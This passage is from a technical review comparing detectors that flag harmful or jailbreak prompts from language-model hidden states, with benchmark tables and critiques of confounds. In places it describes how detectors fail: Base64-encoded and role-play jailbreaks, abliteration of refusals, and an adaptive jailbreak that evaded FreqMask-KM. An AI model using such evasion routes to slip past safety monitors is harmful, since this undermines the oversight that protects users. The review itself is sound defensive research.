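with weights $a_\ell$ learned from labelled prompts under an ℓ1 penalty. This penalty charges the fit for the total absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. A sparse subset of layers consistently did better than either one layer or all of them. In Mistral-7B the largest weights fell on the middle layers and in OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the final ones. The sum also limits how much an unusual norm can do at any one layer, since no $p_\ell$ can exceed 1.

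On Llama-8B, scoring a prompt with every layer took about 0.2 milliseconds, while processing a 256-token prompt took 39.5 milliseconds. Scoring therefore adds about 0.5% to the running time, which is negligible, though much more than you would expect from the amount of arithmetic alone.

### Results on eight datasets

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested MLPM on eight sets of prompts. Four are WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak, ToxicChat and XSTest. The others are Aegis (conversations with a language model, labelled under 13 categories of risk), a moderation set from OpenAI, and HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, which both contain only harmful prompts. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. The last column gives the score a detector would get by flagging every prompt, calculated from the number of harmful prompts in each set.

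| Test set | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.13 | 87.36 | 89.23 | 83.49 | 89.78 | 78.72 |
| HarmBench | 99.58 | 99.16 | 98.51 | 100.00 | 99.37 | 100.00 |
| OpenAI | 72.85 | 70.68 | 74.21 | 72.35 | 72.28 | 47.41 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 99.50 | 99.50 | 100.00 | 96.91 | 99.50 | 100.00 |
| ToxicChat | 69.17 | 66.33 | 76.51 | 64.40 | 70.14 | 22.52 |
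| WildGuardMix | 88.04 | 87.63 | 88.52 | 86.21 | 88.04 | 61.48 |
| WildJailbreak | 94.69 | 93.65 | 97.55 | 92.00 | 97.10 | 95.01 |
| XSTest | 97.44 | 96.10 | 96.91 | 92.23 | 95.26 | 61.28 |
| Average | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 | 88.93 | 70.80 |

With OLMo2-7B, MLPM scores a little over a point higher than the guard model WildGuard. With the other three models, it scores between half a point and three points lower. Both methods learned from the same dataset, so neither had better training data. This is a good result for MLPM, which uses only a few vectors per layer, while WildGuard is a separate language model. Asking a model whether a prompt is safe worked less well. The three models tested this way averaged 72 to 75 over ten wordings of the question, and 83 to 86 with the best wording for each dataset.

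The averages make every detector look better than it is, though. Flagging every prompt would average 70.80, above the original Llama Guard's 67.63 and only slightly below ShieldGemma's 73.10. On WildJailbreak, three of the four MLPM versions do worse than flagging everything. The informative results are on the datasets where flagging everything scores low, and MLPM is weakest on two of these, ToxicChat and the OpenAI set.

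If the Llama-8B version catches 90% of the 362 harmful queries in ToxicChat, an F1 of 69 would mean about 250 false alarms among the 2,491 harmless ones, or 10%. That is much higher than the same detectors' false-alarm rate of about 1% on seven sets of entirely benign prompts. Four of those sets consist of school maths problems, programming tasks, exam questions and hard reasoning puzzles, which hardly anyone would mistake for harmful requests. On Alpaca's general instructions, the rate is 3.9% for Llama-8B and Mistral-7B, 3.2% for Qwen3-8B and 1.5% for OLMo2-7B.

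MLPM flagged 51% of the benign exam questions with DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-8B, but none with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. An operator therefore can't assume that a low false-alarm rate on one model will carry over to another, even when the two share an architecture, as these do.

In a further experiment on WildGuardMix, the model refused whenever MLPM flagged a prompt. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 78% to 16% with Mistral-7B and from 36% to 16% with Llama-8B. The share of harmless prompts refused rose from 1.9% to 6.2% with Mistral-7B and from 2.5% to 5.9% with Llama-8B. Some of these harmless prompts were written to look like jailbreaks, so they are a harder test than maths problems.

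The errors on WildGuardMix cluster by type of harm. All four versions misclassified the same 24% of prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, 19% of those with sexual content and 17% of those about fraud and other illegal activities. They shared no errors on prompts about violence, cyberattacks or hate speech. Some of the missed prompts are debatable, such as one that asks the model to play a mediator between quarrelling constellations and suggest ways to curb free speech if necessary.

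### What the Mahalanobis distance contributes

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also swapped out the distance measure and the combination of layers separately. The scores are averages over the same eight sets.

| Distance | Layers | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | last only | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Euclidean | several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
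| Mahalanobis | last only | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

When only the last layer is used, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance adds between 6 and 10 points. On Llama-8B, the score rises from 77.17 to 86.25. Flagging every prompt as harmful would average 70.80, so the Euclidean score is poor and the Mahalanobis score is respectable.

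The gain from replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the kind of prompt. On WildJailbreak, where every prompt is long, elaborate and adversarial, the change raises Llama-8B's last-layer score from 73.70 to 91.19. On XSTest's single-sentence questions, it raises the score only from 93.85 to 94.85. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B show the same contrast, and Qwen3-8B shows a weaker one. A plausible explanation is that role-play and invented scenarios move the hidden state a long way in directions unrelated to harm, and Mahalanobis distance discounts these movements. It may also discount differences in length, if length varies widely within each class. When two prompts differ in little except harm, there is less to discount, so Euclidean distance already works.

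Rescaling doesn't always help. On the OpenAI set, with several layers, Euclidean distance scores higher than the rescaled distance in three of the four models, for example 76.04 against 72.85 with Llama-8B. The covariance matrix comes from WildGuardMix, and the directions along which hidden states vary there may differ from those in another collection.

The gain over the last layer overstates the benefit of combining layers, because the last layer is seldom the best one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared MLPM with the best single layer for each model, which they picked by its performance on the test sets. This gives that layer an unfair advantage, and MLPM still beat it, but by less than a point in every model. On Mistral-7B, the last layer scores 84.18, the best layer 86.98 and the combination 87.55. The weighted sum is useful mainly because it removes the need to know in advance which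 layer to use.

A single layer of MLPM has the same form as logistic regression, so the two can draw the same boundaries and differ only in how they set the weights. On the last layer, the Gaussian method averages 86.25 on Llama-8B and logistic regression averages 84.51. The Gaussian method also leads on OLMo2-7B (89.44 to 86.82) and Qwen3-8B (85.36 to 84.36), and trails by 0.14 on Mistral-7B. Logistic regression can use any direction that separates the training prompts, including one that reflects quirks of how a dataset was put together. The Gaussian method computes its weights from two averages and a covariance matrix, so it has less room to fit such quirks. More flexible classifiers, including a small neural network, did no better than the Gaussian method on any of the four models.

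Replacing last-token states with mean-pooled ones lowered MLPM's average score by between 1.7 points (Llama-8B) and 3.3 points (Mistral-7B). We would expect a drop if the first token and the length of the prompt contaminate the mean, but this drop is modest and could have other causes. For example, a mean gives equal weight to early tokens, whose states can't reflect how the request ends.

### The choice of reference prompts

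To measure how much the choice of reference set matters, Chrabąszcz and colleagues built MLPM from Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix separately, and then from all three combined.

HarmBench shows the effect most clearly. It contains no safe prompts, so the share of harmful prompts caught can be calculated from the F1 score. With Mistral-7B, MLPM catches 98% of them when its centroids come from WildGuardMix, 62% with Aegis and 52% with ToxicChat. The language model and the formula are the same in all three cases. ToxicChat's queries come from users of an open-source chatbot, who seldom write requests like HarmBench's, so the average of its harmful queries is in the wrong place for detecting HarmBench prompts.

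When the reference prompts come from ToxicChat, Llama-8B's score on ToxicChat's test portion rises from 69 to 84, so the hidden states contain much of what the detector needs. The score on the OpenAI set also rises, from 73 to 77, even though none of the reference prompts come from it. But the score on Aegis falls from 85 to 71, and the score on WildGuardMix falls from 88 to 77. People who label real chat queries for toxicity and people who label synthetic prompts for harmfulness seem to apply somewhat different standards, and one pair of centroids can't fit both. Pooling all three datasets is a reasonable compromise, with scores of 78 on ToxicChat and 88 on WildGuardMix.

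MLPM still transfers better than the two most similar earlier classifiers, which also use hidden states. Its average was higher than theirs in 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and training data. These averages include the test portion of the training dataset, which makes all the methods look better than they would on wholly unfamiliar prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that this is a general problem for probes by withholding entire datasets from training.

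MLPM needs few examples. With 1,000 randomly chosen WildGuardMix prompts, it scores 86.18 on Llama-8B, 85.05 on Mistral-7B, 87.07 on OLMo2-7B and 83.96 on Qwen3-8B, all within about three points of its scores with the full dataset. With 100 prompts, it scores between 79 and 86. This is surprising for a method that inverts a matrix with thousands of rows, and the stabilised estimate of the inverse must help a lot.

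It is less clear which datasets these scores cover. According to the table's caption, they are averages over all the harmful datasets, but according to the main text, they are for WildGuardMix alone. The two rival methods' full-data scores in the table are identical to their WildGuardMix scores. The experiment may therefore show only that 1,000 prompts suffice for new prompts from the same source, which is a weaker claim than that they suffice for prompts from eight different sources.

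### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The main results all come from instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and, usually, to refuse some of them. With the corresponding base models, MLPM's average falls from 88.30 to 78.34 on Llama-8B, from 87.55 to 77.63 on Mistral-7B, from 90.18 to 79.99 on OLMo2-7B and from 85.95 to 81.82 on Qwen3-8B.

Most of this loss is on data from outside the training set. Without instruction tuning, Llama-8B loses 5 points on WildGuardMix but 21 on XSTest, where it falls from 97 to 76. XSTest's safe questions share vocabulary with its unsafe ones, so a detector that relies on alarming words will do badly there. The base model's hidden states seem to separate prompts more by vocabulary, and less by what the prompts ask for, than the tuned model's do.

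On checkpoints saved during OLMo2-7B's training, MLPM's average score rose from 50 after 1 billion tokens of text to 72 after 42 billion and 80 after the full 5 trillion. For most of the first 42 billion tokens, flagging every prompt would have scored higher than MLPM. The first round of instruction tuning raised MLPM's average to 90, and later rounds added less than a point.

Maruyama and Pace tested the simplest version of the two-centroid method on checkpoints of the related Olmo 3 7B. They drew a line from the average of Alpaca prompts to the average of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and scored new prompts by their projection onto it, with no covariance matrix. The AUROC was about 0.9 even at the earliest checkpoint, when the model had learned almost nothing. When they had a language model paraphrase the test prompts, the AUROC at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6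 and 0.8. After instruction tuning, the AUROC was high on the paraphrased prompts too.

They argue that even random vectors differ from word to word, so a centroid can record which words are common in each set. The post is informal, and LessWrong rejected it under the same automatic rule as the Pythia experiment. But the result fits the base-model scores, and it is a serious warning about the simple method. If two centroids can separate harmful from safe prompts in a network that has learned nothing, a high AUROC on such a pair of datasets is very weak evidence that the distance tracks harm.

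### Prompt length

Chrabąszcz and colleagues report no test in which harmful and harmless prompts have the same length, in the main text or the appendices. Prompt length comes up only in the timing measurements, which use inputs of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

XSTest is the nearest substitute, since its safe and unsafe questions should match closely in length. On Llama-8B, the detector reaches an F1 of 97.44, or roughly 10 mistakes in 446 prompts, even though its reference prompts came from another dataset. A score that mainly tracked length could not be this accurate. Even the Euclidean version on the last layer reaches 93.85.

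But this doesn't rule out an effect of length on other datasets. XSTest's prompts are all short, so a weight on length would barely change their ranking. The same weight could matter a great deal on ToxicChat, where a query may be a few words or a pasted document. A simple check would be to plot each layer's score $z_\ell$, which is a single number per prompt, against token count, separately for safe and harmful prompts. This would show whether longer prompts score higher among prompts with the same label.

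## Distance from safe prompts alone: LatentBiopsy and related detectors

MLPM needs harmful examples, and which prompts it catches depends heavily on the examples used. A detector built from safe prompts alone avoids this problem by flagging anything unusual compared with them. Llorente-Saguer proposed a very simple version, LatentBiopsy, in March 2026.

### The angle and its score

LatentBiopsy starts from the last-token states of 200 Alpaca prompts at one layer. It finds the direction in which those 200 vectors vary most, known as their first principal component. If $c$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a prompt with last-token state $h$ lies at the angle

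$$\theta(h) = \arccos\frac{h\cdot c}{\lVert h\rVert} .$$

The 200 safe prompts have angles of their own, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The score measures how unlikely a new angle would be under a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation:

$$s(h) = \frac{(\theta(h)-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \text{constant}.$$

A prompt scores high if its angle is much larger or much smaller than the average for safe prompts. In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, safe prompts average 67 degrees, with a standard deviation of 16. AdvBench prompts average 104 degrees, which is 2.4 standard deviations higher, and a prompt at 29 degrees would get the same score.

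Llorente-Saguer chose an angle over a Euclidean distance so that the score would reflect what a prompt means, not the strength of a concept or the growth of norms with depth. Dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ removes the norm from LatentBiopsy's score, so prompt length can't affect the score through the norm, which would be the most direct way.

His own comparisons only partly support the choice. On Qwen3.5, cosine distance from the safe centroid had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.05 lower than LatentBiopsy's. On Qwen2.5, the two were within 0.01 of each other, and cosine distance was slightly ahead in two of the three versions. Euclidean distance also came close to LatentBiopsy in two Qwen2.5 versions, but at some layers it ranked harmful and safe prompts in reverse order.

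### Results on six small models

The tests cover the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, two small open models from Alibaba. Abliteration stops a model from refusing by removing from its weights a single direction that drives refusal. The harmful test prompts come from AdvBench, and the safe ones are another 520 Alpaca prompts and the safe half of XSTest. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the angles in radians.

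| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against Alpaca | Alpaca angles | AdvBench angles | XSTest mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 base | 0.964 | 1.161 ± 0.272 | 1.811 ± 0.034 | 1.094 |
| Qwen3.5 instruction-tuned | 0.950 | 1.178 ± 0.267 | 1.801 ± 0.030 | 1.104 |
| Qwen3.5 abliterated | 0.952 | 1.175 ± 0.267 | 1.802 ± 0.031 | 1.104 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.959 | 1.819 ± 0.188 | 1.357 ± 0.034 | 1.821 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 0.942 | 1.764 ± 0.183 | 1.316 ± 0.035 | 1.777 |
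| Qwen2.5 abliterated | 0.937 | 1.904 ± 0.250 | 1.301 ± 0.052 | 1.962 |

Against XSTest, the AUROC was 1.000 for all six. Every AdvBench prompt scored higher than every XSTest question.

Llorente-Saguer argues from these results that the models represent harmful intent geometrically. XSTest's questions contain alarming words, yet their angles are close to the safe average, so vocabulary alone can't explain the scores. Abliteration changes the AUROC by at most 0.005, which suggests to him that recognising harm and refusing it are separate mechanisms. If so, an outside detector could still recognise harmful prompts after someone removes a model's refusals. Detection works slightly better on base models than on instruction-tuned ones, so he suspects the geometry forms during pretraining.

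With about 100 safe prompts, the method reaches an AUROC above 0.90 at nearly all layers, and adding the prompts in a different order hardly changes the result. Using angles from several principal components instead of one lowers the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. Scoring takes less than half a millisecond.

The false alarm rate is less encouraging. The paper's precision figures imply that a threshold that catches 90% of AdvBench prompts also flags between 7% and 13% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. For the best of the six models, precision averages about 0.94 over all thresholds. If it is also about 0.94 at strict thresholds, a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca prompts would catch only about 15% of the harmful ones.

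### Harmful intent or a shared format

The angles of harmful prompts vary much less than those of safe prompts. Their standard deviation is about 0.03 radians, or 2 degrees, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts on Qwen3.5 and 0.18 to 0.25 on Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer thinks the simplest explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template, which gives them almost identical last-token states, and he names this as the study's main limitation. He doubts that the similar angles are a sign of harm itself, even though the prompts cover topics as different as malware, forged documents and bomb recipes.

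Differences in punctuation make that explanation more likely. AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts rarely do, and the March paper doesn't mention removing it. If the last token is the same in every harmful prompt but varies among the safe ones, the harmful prompts' hidden states will be more alike. XSTest's questions end in a question mark, which would separate them from AdvBench just as cleanly.

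The results at different layers also suggest a surface difference more than a difference in intent. On Qwen3.5, the AUROC against XSTest is 1.000 at every layer, including the earliest. After one or two layers, a last-token state still mostly reflects the token itself, and the model has done little of the processing needed to identify the purpose of the whole request. A difference between punctuation marks would already be detectable.

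The abliteration result is consistent with both explanations. Removing the refusal direction shouldn't stop a model from representing a full stop or a sentence template, and a base model represents these too. The result does rule out that the score merely tracks refusal.

Part of the difference in spread also comes from the method. LatentBiopsy measures angles from the direction in which safe prompts vary most, so the safe angles are bound to be spread out, and another set of prompts will tend to look narrower. When an experiment in the appendix used harmful prompts as the reference instead, new harmful prompts looked more anomalous than safe ones, and Llorente-Saguer calls the harmful set "diffuse". How compact a set looks seems to depend heavily on which set's principal component is used as the reference direction.

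Harmful prompts have larger angles than the safe average on Qwen3.5 and smaller angles on Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer treats this reversal as an open question about the models, and as the reason for a score that treats both sides alike. The reversal may only reflect the arbitrary sign of a principal component. The vectors $c$ and $-c$ describe the same line, and swapping them turns every angle $\theta$ into $\pi-\theta$. For the Qwen3.5 base model, the swap would move the safe mean from 1.161 to 1.981 and the harmful mean from 1.811 to 1.331, which would make them similar to the corresponding Qwen2.5 means of 1.819 and 1.357.

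The choice of layer is a smaller concern. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the same harmful and safe prompts he used for the final results. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, and it means the full procedure does use harmful examples. But he points out that no layer's AUROC fell below 0.88, so choosing the best layer can have added only a few points.

His list of limitations also includes the lack of adversarial tests and of models from outside the Qwen families, and the difficulty of setting a threshold. It doesn't include prompt length, and the paper reports neither the lengths of its test prompts nor a comparison at equal length. Using the angle removes the effect of the norm, but length could still affect the direction of the last-token state. A simple first test would be to score XSTest's unsafe questions, which have the same form as the safe ones. They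 should score like AdvBench prompts if LatentBiopsy detects harm, or like the safe questions if it detects the form of the sentence.

Llorente-Saguer's follow-up, which also compared pooling methods, supplies part of the missing evidence. He stripped the final punctuation, tested 12 small models and added harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. In these tests, every score that used no harmful examples, including the angle from the safe centroid, had an AUROC below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the same vectors, the direction from the average safe state to the average harmful one, computed from 100 examples of each, reached an AUROC of 0.975, so the vectors contained information about harmfulness that distance from safe prompts captured poorly.

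The follow-up doesn't test LatentBiopsy directly, because it used max-pooled states and plain angles rather than measuring how unusual each angle was. The drop therefore can't be attributed to punctuation alone. The follow-up also found that the direction from safe to harmful prompts is about 82 degrees from the first principal component of the safe prompts. So, at least for max-pooled states, the main variation among safe prompts has little to do with how harmful prompts differ from them.

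### Distance to clusters of sparse features

A single reference direction is a crude summary of the range of safe prompts. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, divide safe examples into many groups and measure a new prompt's distance to the nearest group. They also replace raw hidden states with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. These entries are called features, and most have zero strength on any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, whereas the raw coordinates of a hidden state generally don't.

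Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, uses a dictionary of 16,384 features. It sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters by their feature strengths, then keeps only the 25 to 400 features that are active most often across the safe data. A new input goes to the cluster with the nearest centroid $\mu$, and its score is the ℓ1 distance over the set $M$ of retained features,

$$s = \sum_{j\in M} |z_j-\mu_j| ,$$

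where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$.

Chen and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token of the model's response, so their detector can't block a request before the model has answered. The roughly 206,000 safe examples include school maths, code, Alpaca, the harmless parts of the test benchmarks and the model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks. The unsafe examples are HarmBench attacks, harmful requests from BeaverTails and hateful text from ToxiGen. Harmful and harmless examples therefore come partly from the same sources, which makes the test harder to pass on style alone than LatentBiopsy's.

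The table gives the average AUROC over these three categories. For comparison, it includes a single Mahalanobis distance from the safe mean, computed on the raw hidden states, and a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. In the last column, the safe test examples also include harmless text of unfamiliar kinds.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | Single Mahalanobis distance | Trained probe | FreqMask-KM, unfamiliar harmless text added |
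|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 0.265 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 0.522 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 0.386 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 | 0.454 |

On familiar kinds of text, FreqMask-KM works fairly well on the five larger models, but its clusters and sparse features improve only modestly on the single Mahalanobis distance, and on Gemma they do worse. At a threshold that flags 5% of safe examples, FreqMask-KM catches 26% to 68% of unsafe ones, compared with 88% to 96% for the trained probe.

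Performance can also depend on the number of clusters. On Ministral-8B, the AUROC is 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with either 25 or 100. Chen and colleagues chose the number for each model by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute. An operator with only safe data couldn't tell which number works best.

They also compared ways of measuring the distance to a cluster, again on the sparse features. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean, and the Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance matrix fitted to each cluster.

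| Model | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.743 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.770 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.785 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances perform similarly on most models. Mahalanobis distance performs best on Gemma but far worse than the others on LLaMA3 and Qwen3, although it greatly improved results in MLPM. This is probably because there is less data for estimating each covariance matrix. MLPM estimates one matrix per layer from the whole reference set, whereas this method estimates a separate matrix for each cluster from a fraction of the examples. Chen and colleagues found that most models needed heavy stabilisation of the matrix, which fits this explanation.

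They then found that unsafe inputs mostly activate the same features as safe ones, but at different strengths. Within a typical cluster on LLaMA3, the features active in most safe examples and those active in most unsafe examples overlap by 95%, and the overlap is at least 94% on every model. Active features generally get stronger as the hidden state grows, so FreqMask-KM is magnitude-based. The paper's ablations vary the clusters, features, distance and layer, but don't separate the overall size of the hidden state from the pattern of strengths within it.

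### When harmless text is unfamiliar

The last column of the first table in this comparison shows results after adding two collections of harmless text that the safe data had not covered, HellaSwag (sentence-completion problems) and a set of ordinary requests for help. On three of the six models the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the unsafe examples tended to look more normal than the harmless ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, FreqMask-KM flagged 12% of the new harmless text on GPT-oss and 92% on Qwen2.

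This failure follows from what such a detector estimates. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt $x$ is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{safe})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{safe})} .$$

Distance from safe prompts is a proxy for $p(x\mid\text{safe})$ and doesn't account for how common a prompt is among harmful ones. Suppose one in 10,000 safe prompts and one in 100,000 harmful prompts are sentence-completion problems. The detector flags these problems because they are rare among safe prompts, even though seeing one should lower the odds of harm by a factor of ten. Distance indicates harm only if harmful prompts occur mainly where safe ones are scarce.

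Chen and colleagues recover much of the lost performance by rescaling the score separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. This raises the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. It works because the two kinds of text concentrate in different clusters. Half of the unsafe examples fall into two to nine clusters, half of the unfamiliar harmless ones fall into one to three, and the two groups never share a cluster.

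The recovery is impressive, but 1% here means about 3,100 unsafe examples. The harmless test texts come from the same two collections as the labels, so the experiment doesn't test performance on a third, unfamiliar collection. On every model, some clusters have unsafe examples nearer to the centroid than safe ones, so the rescaling has to reverse the score there. Chen and colleagues warn that operators troubled by false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more harm, and advise against relying on such a detector alone.

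Attacks that look typical are also a problem. On LLaMA3, an adaptive jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 AdvBench requests, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. The attacker targeted only the model's refusals and did not try to fool the detector. Ganguly and colleagues argue that an attack has to look atypical to succeed. This result counts against that argument, although their detector examines the prompt and FreqMask-KM examines the end of the response.

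The same weakness appears in detectors for models that take images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct features of harmless inputs and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. JailDAM separated malicious inputs well from harmless inputs like those it had learned from. But its scores for VQA-RAD, a set of harmless questions about medical scans, overlapped almost completely with those for the malicious inputs.

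### Far from both classes: AdaptiveGuard

One response is to keep novelty and harm as separate questions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use a small guard model based on GPT-2 that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. Alongside it, they compute the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's mean-pooled hidden state to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. If even the smaller distance is too large,

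$$\min(d_{\text{safe}},\, d_{\text{unsafe}}) > \tau ,$$

the prompt counts as unfamiliar. The best threshold was the distance that only 1% of the training prompts exceed. An unfamiliar prompt doesn't get a new verdict from this rule. It triggers an update of the guard model, so that the guard can learn a new kind of attack.

Detectors that flag unfamiliar prompts are needed because guard models can miss disguised harmful requests. In a preliminary test by Yang and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 72% of plain unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts written in Base64, a simple text encoding. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds as unfamiliar, but also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts. When updated on the jailbreaks it detected, it reached its best performance on a new kind of attack after a median of two examples.

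However, every unfamiliar prompt in the test was a jailbreak. The ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe, came from Aegis, as the training prompts did. The experiment therefore shows that AdaptiveGuard can tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, but not how it handles a harmless prompt in an unfamiliar format. Yang and colleagues also used 17,176 other jailbreaks in training as examples of unfamiliar prompts, which biases the guard's detection of unfamiliar prompts towards attacks.

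Prompt length is a particular concern for AdaptiveGuard because Yang and colleagues trained it only on prompts of under 100 characters, to match the queries of a toll-road company's customers. Many of the jailbreaks wrap a request in long instructions, and Base64 encoding turns a short request into many more tokens. GPT-2's hidden state for the first token also has an unusually large norm, which makes the mean-pooled states depend on length. AdaptiveGuard tests only the smaller of two distances, so the squared norm doesn't cancel as it would if the two were compared. The paper compares AdaptiveGuard's distance with three other measures of novelty, but not with a plain token count.

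Fast updating makes false alarms more harmful. In the experiments, the guard learned only from real jailbreaks, but in a live service a customer might paste in an invoice or write in a language missing from the training set, and the same rule would trigger an update. The guard can learn a new attack from two examples, so if the system labels such prompts unsafe without human review, the guard could learn to block invoices just as quickly.

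## Discounting variation within each class: discriminant directions

With labelled examples of both classes, a detector can learn which differences between prompts to discount. Linear discriminant analysis takes the line between the two class centroids and applies the same rescaling as Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary widely within each class.

### Choosing the direction

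Let $\delta = \mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}$ be the difference between the centroids. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, which measures how hidden states vary around the centroid of their own class. Projecting a hidden state $h$ onto a direction $w$ gives one number, $w^{\top}h$. The class averages of that number differ by $w^{\top}\delta$, and its variance within a class is $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The discriminant direction makes the first large relative to the second by maximising

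$$J(w)=\frac{(w^{\top}\delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

Substituting $u=\Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns this into

$$J=\frac{(u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

which depends only on the angle between $u$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. It is largest when the two are parallel, and converting back gives

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

If the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its gap divided by its variance. MLPM uses the direction given by these weights at each layer.

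The inverse covariance can also cancel unwanted variation that two coordinates share. Suppose one coordinate records harm plus length and another records only length. Harm has a variance of 1, length has a variance of 9, and the two classes have the same average length. The mean difference then uses only the first coordinate, which includes the variation in length. The discriminant direction has weights of 1 and −1, so it subtracts the second coordinate from the first, leaving only harm.

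### Estimating the covariance

The covariance has to be estimated from data. With 100 prompts in each class and 4,096 coordinates, the prompts vary around their class means in at most 198 independent directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,898 is exactly zero, so the formula would divide by zero. With somewhat more prompts than coordinates, the inverse exists but is still unreliable, because the smallest estimated variances tend to be too small and the inverse gives those directions the largest weights.

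The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,S+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I .$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance. If the average is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an estimated variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and one of 9 becomes 8.2. At $\alpha=1$ the covariance no longer affects the direction, which is then that of the plain mean difference. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates a suitable $\alpha$ from the data.

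### Herald

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) present Herald, a detector that applies discriminant analysis to every layer of a language model. They reject the plain mean difference because it ignores variation among prompts with the same label, which differ in length, wording and rhetorical style.

Herald fits one discriminant direction $v_\ell$ per layer to the last-token states of WildGuardMix prompts, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine

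$$p_\ell=\frac{h_\ell\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert},$$

which removes the norm of the hidden state. The values $p_1,\dots,p_L$ trace a path through the layers, and Herald summarises it in seven numbers. Here they are for two invented paths through a five-layer model, with an onset threshold of 0.10.

| Summary | 0.02, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.05, −0.04, 0.06, −0.02, 0.04 |
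|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.194 | 0.018 |
| Total rise, last minus first | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Mean absolute curvature | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Share of steps that rise | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Onset layer, the first above the threshold | 3 | none |
| Value at the onset layer | 0.15 | none |

Curvature is the average size of $p_{\ell+1}-2p_\ell+p_{\ell-1}$, which is zero on a straight line. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the first path for harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine stays near zero for about eight layers, then rises steadily and ends above roughly 0.4. For harmless prompts, the cosine stays flat or oscillates around zero.

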